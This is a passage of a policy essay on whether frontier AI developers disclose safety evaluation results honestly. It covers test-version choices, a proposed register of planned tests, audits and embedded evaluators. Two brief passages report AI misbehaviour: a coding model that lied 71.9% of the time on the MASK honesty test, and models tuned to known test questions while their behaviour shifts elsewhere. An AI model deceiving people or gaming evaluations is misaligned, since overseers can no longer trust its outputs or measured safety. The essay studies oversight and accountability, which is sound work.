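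The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticized Anthropic for not including a human uplift trial in its latest round of risk assessment. Such a trial compares how well people complete a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The finding does not give Anthropic's reason. One possible reason is cost, because a trial needs volunteers and supervision, while an automated test can run overnight. If Anthropic ran no trial, it withheld no result, but readers still lacked some of the most direct evidence about whether the model helps people do harm.

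In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, so o3 seemed no more capable. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a version in which each question has a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, but OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation because its report was already out. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version did not show.

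In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. She objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts as an agent. Outsiders could challenge xAI's argument because both the rule and the score were public. Developers also sometimes correct their own published errors. Abraham and Bucknall note that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 openly corrects an error in an earlier report.

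Meta's report on Muse Spark includes both a worrying finding and a reassuring one. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), which compared eight release documents, Meta concluded that the model probably posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but an acceptable risk with them.

None of these cases proves that a developer suppressed a bad result, but developers have a motive to do so. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under that policy, a model that crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals continued. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments because of this pressure.

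### Have disclosure rules changed what developers publish?

Researchers could score reports from 2026 against the STREAM criteria that Reed and colleagues applied to reports from 2025. A higher score would show that reporting had improved, but not why, because a system card from September 2026 could reflect any of four earlier events. The EU's duties for new models began in August 2025, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and the EU gained its enforcement powers in August.

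The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. SB 53 presumably applied to both companies, so it cannot by itself explain why they moved in opposite directions. A company's rank also depends on how its rivals perform, and the index grades much more than disclosure.

Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher for transparency than companies that hadn't signed. The Code may have caused this difference, or companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign it.

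The response to AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, shows why counting published documents is a poor way to measure a disclosure law's success. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents after the law took effect. But OpenAI's document describes its sources in broad terms, such as "publicly available data", and Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Ads to YouTube.

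The evidence is better for safety frameworks, which determine the assessments that developers must summarize under SB 53. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive framework versions and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified the material changes. The accounts did not make clear what had changed for 64% of these changes, and for 30% they didn't mention even the general type of change. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies more often failed to make these clear than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%). An AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed part of it, but no other person coded the changes independently.

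Anthropic does better than most developers because, since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has published each revision with every change marked. For its separate framework written to comply with SB 53, Anthropic lists the changes across four versions, but the three earlier texts are no longer available, so readers can't check the list. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes but not to list them. Zhu proposes requiring the list as well.

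The filings that could show whether published results are complete remain mostly confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers could produce public reports with little extra work by redacting the internal-use summaries they already file in California and will soon file in New York. Researchers could then compare the redacted summaries with the published results, although outsiders would still struggle to verify the summaries' contents, according to the paper.

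### A study that could measure the effect

A proper test would need a register of planned evaluations. Before running a test that it intends to use in a release decision, the developer would record:

- the model version and the safeguards;
- the number of attempts and how it will treat invalid runs;
- the main result it will report;
- the result that it would consider worrying.

A drug company nearly always wants its trial to succeed, but an AI developer may advertise a high score for hacking ability to security customers and find the same score embarrassing in a safety report. It therefore matters more for AI than for drugs that the developer states beforehand which result it wants. Otherwise, a researcher can't tell which results the developer had a reason to hide.

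Developers could keep the details secret until the model's release. Reuel and colleagues suggest publishing a *hash* of the plan, a short code calculated from its text. The code doesn't reveal the plan, but changing even one word of the plan would change the code. When the developer discloses the plan, anyone can confirm that it is the original.

A register wouldn't have to prevent sensible changes to registered plans. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) registered its plan and then openly departed from it. The study tested six models in four set-ups and found that one, which splits a task into parts and combines the answers, shifted measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The researchers replaced their planned statistical method and recorded the change. They also couldn't control a setting on GPT-5.2, so they repeated the analysis without that model and found a shift of 7.4 points.

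It would be harder to make the register complete. A clinical trial needs patients and months of work, but a developer can run many AI tests in an afternoon and then register only the one that went well. An auditor would therefore have to check the register against the developer's computing records.

A regulator or auditor would then compare each registered test with the system card and classify it as accurately published, published with a different method or result, or unpublished. To avoid bias, one team could record the system card's contents before another team opens the filing. The authority could publish totals without revealing confidential results. Public bodies already make part of this comparison. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, lists the developer's self-reported result beside its own in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

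The study would also need to include developers that the rule didn't cover, to separate the rule's effect from everything else that happened in the same year. Suppose covered developers accurately published 50% of their worrying results before the rule and 80% afterwards, while the other developers went from 50% to 65%. The study would attribute 15 points of the 30-point increase to the rule, because the other developers improved by 15 points without it.

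That calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the rule, which is doubtful. Developers outside the rules tend to be smaller, and the incidents of 2026 put more pressure on the largest companies. Developers outside the rules would also have to join the register voluntarily, and the most candid ones are the most likely to do so. If these volunteers had little room left to improve, the study could overstate the rule's effect.

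A regulator could get a more reliable answer by randomly choosing half of each developer's registered tests and telling the developer in advance that it will publish a reconciliation of the filed and public figures for those tests, which it would name. If the developer reported those tests more accurately than the rest, neither differences between companies nor a scandal that affected both halves could explain it. The number of developers would still limit how reliable the answer is. Twelve companies with 40 tests each would provide 480 tests, but a single policy could determine how a company reports all 40 of its own.

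It is too late to do this for SB 53, because nobody kept a register before the law took effect. The New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027 and apply to largely the same companies. A future federal law would offer a better opportunity if the register existed before the law took effect. One candidate is the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. It would require transparency reports from all frontier developers and yearly independent audits of the larger ones, according to Hashim in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

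### Proposals for independent audits

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check only compliance with its law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors also verify a company's safety claims against confidential records and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second, which it recommends for the leading developers, would rely less on what the company tells the auditor.

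An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues don't think the third or fourth level is feasible yet. For now, an audit might miss a test that a company deliberately concealed. Brundage and colleagues also worry that companies could look for a lenient auditor, and they recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a body that supervises the auditors.

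Another proposal is to place evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. In a trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes both visits and reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators.

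Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously at the developer and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive details, but the evaluator would have the final say over the text and would state whether a redaction affected the conclusions. These terms are considerably stronger than METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI to approve the post. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites another independent assessment that METR has already published, on how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic.

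Unlike outsiders, embedded evaluators could look up which tests the company ran and compare them with the system card. Charnock and colleagues focus on monitoring, security controls and model behaviour, so this comparison would have to be added to the evaluators' terms.

### The danger of fixing outdated tests

Gallagher argues that audits achieve little if companies write the standards themselves, since an auditor would only confirm that a company had met an easy target. She points to financial accounting, where an expert body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. By contrast, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed methods may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards.

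The virology test supports Ball's point. If a law in April 2025 had made the single-answer version the official test, developers could have kept reporting that o3 was no better than o1, even after a harder version showed otherwise. Abraham and Bucknall warn that if a test is fixed, developers may also optimize for the known questions while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest changing the questions regularly or giving trusted testers a secret set, but expect this only to reduce the problem.

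A register avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't impose an official method. A developer that found a better test could switch to it and report results from both the old and new tests for one release. Readers would then have seen both sets of scores for o3. But regulators would have to tolerate changes that developers record. If they fined developers for every departure from the plan, developers would keep running tests they knew were obsolete.
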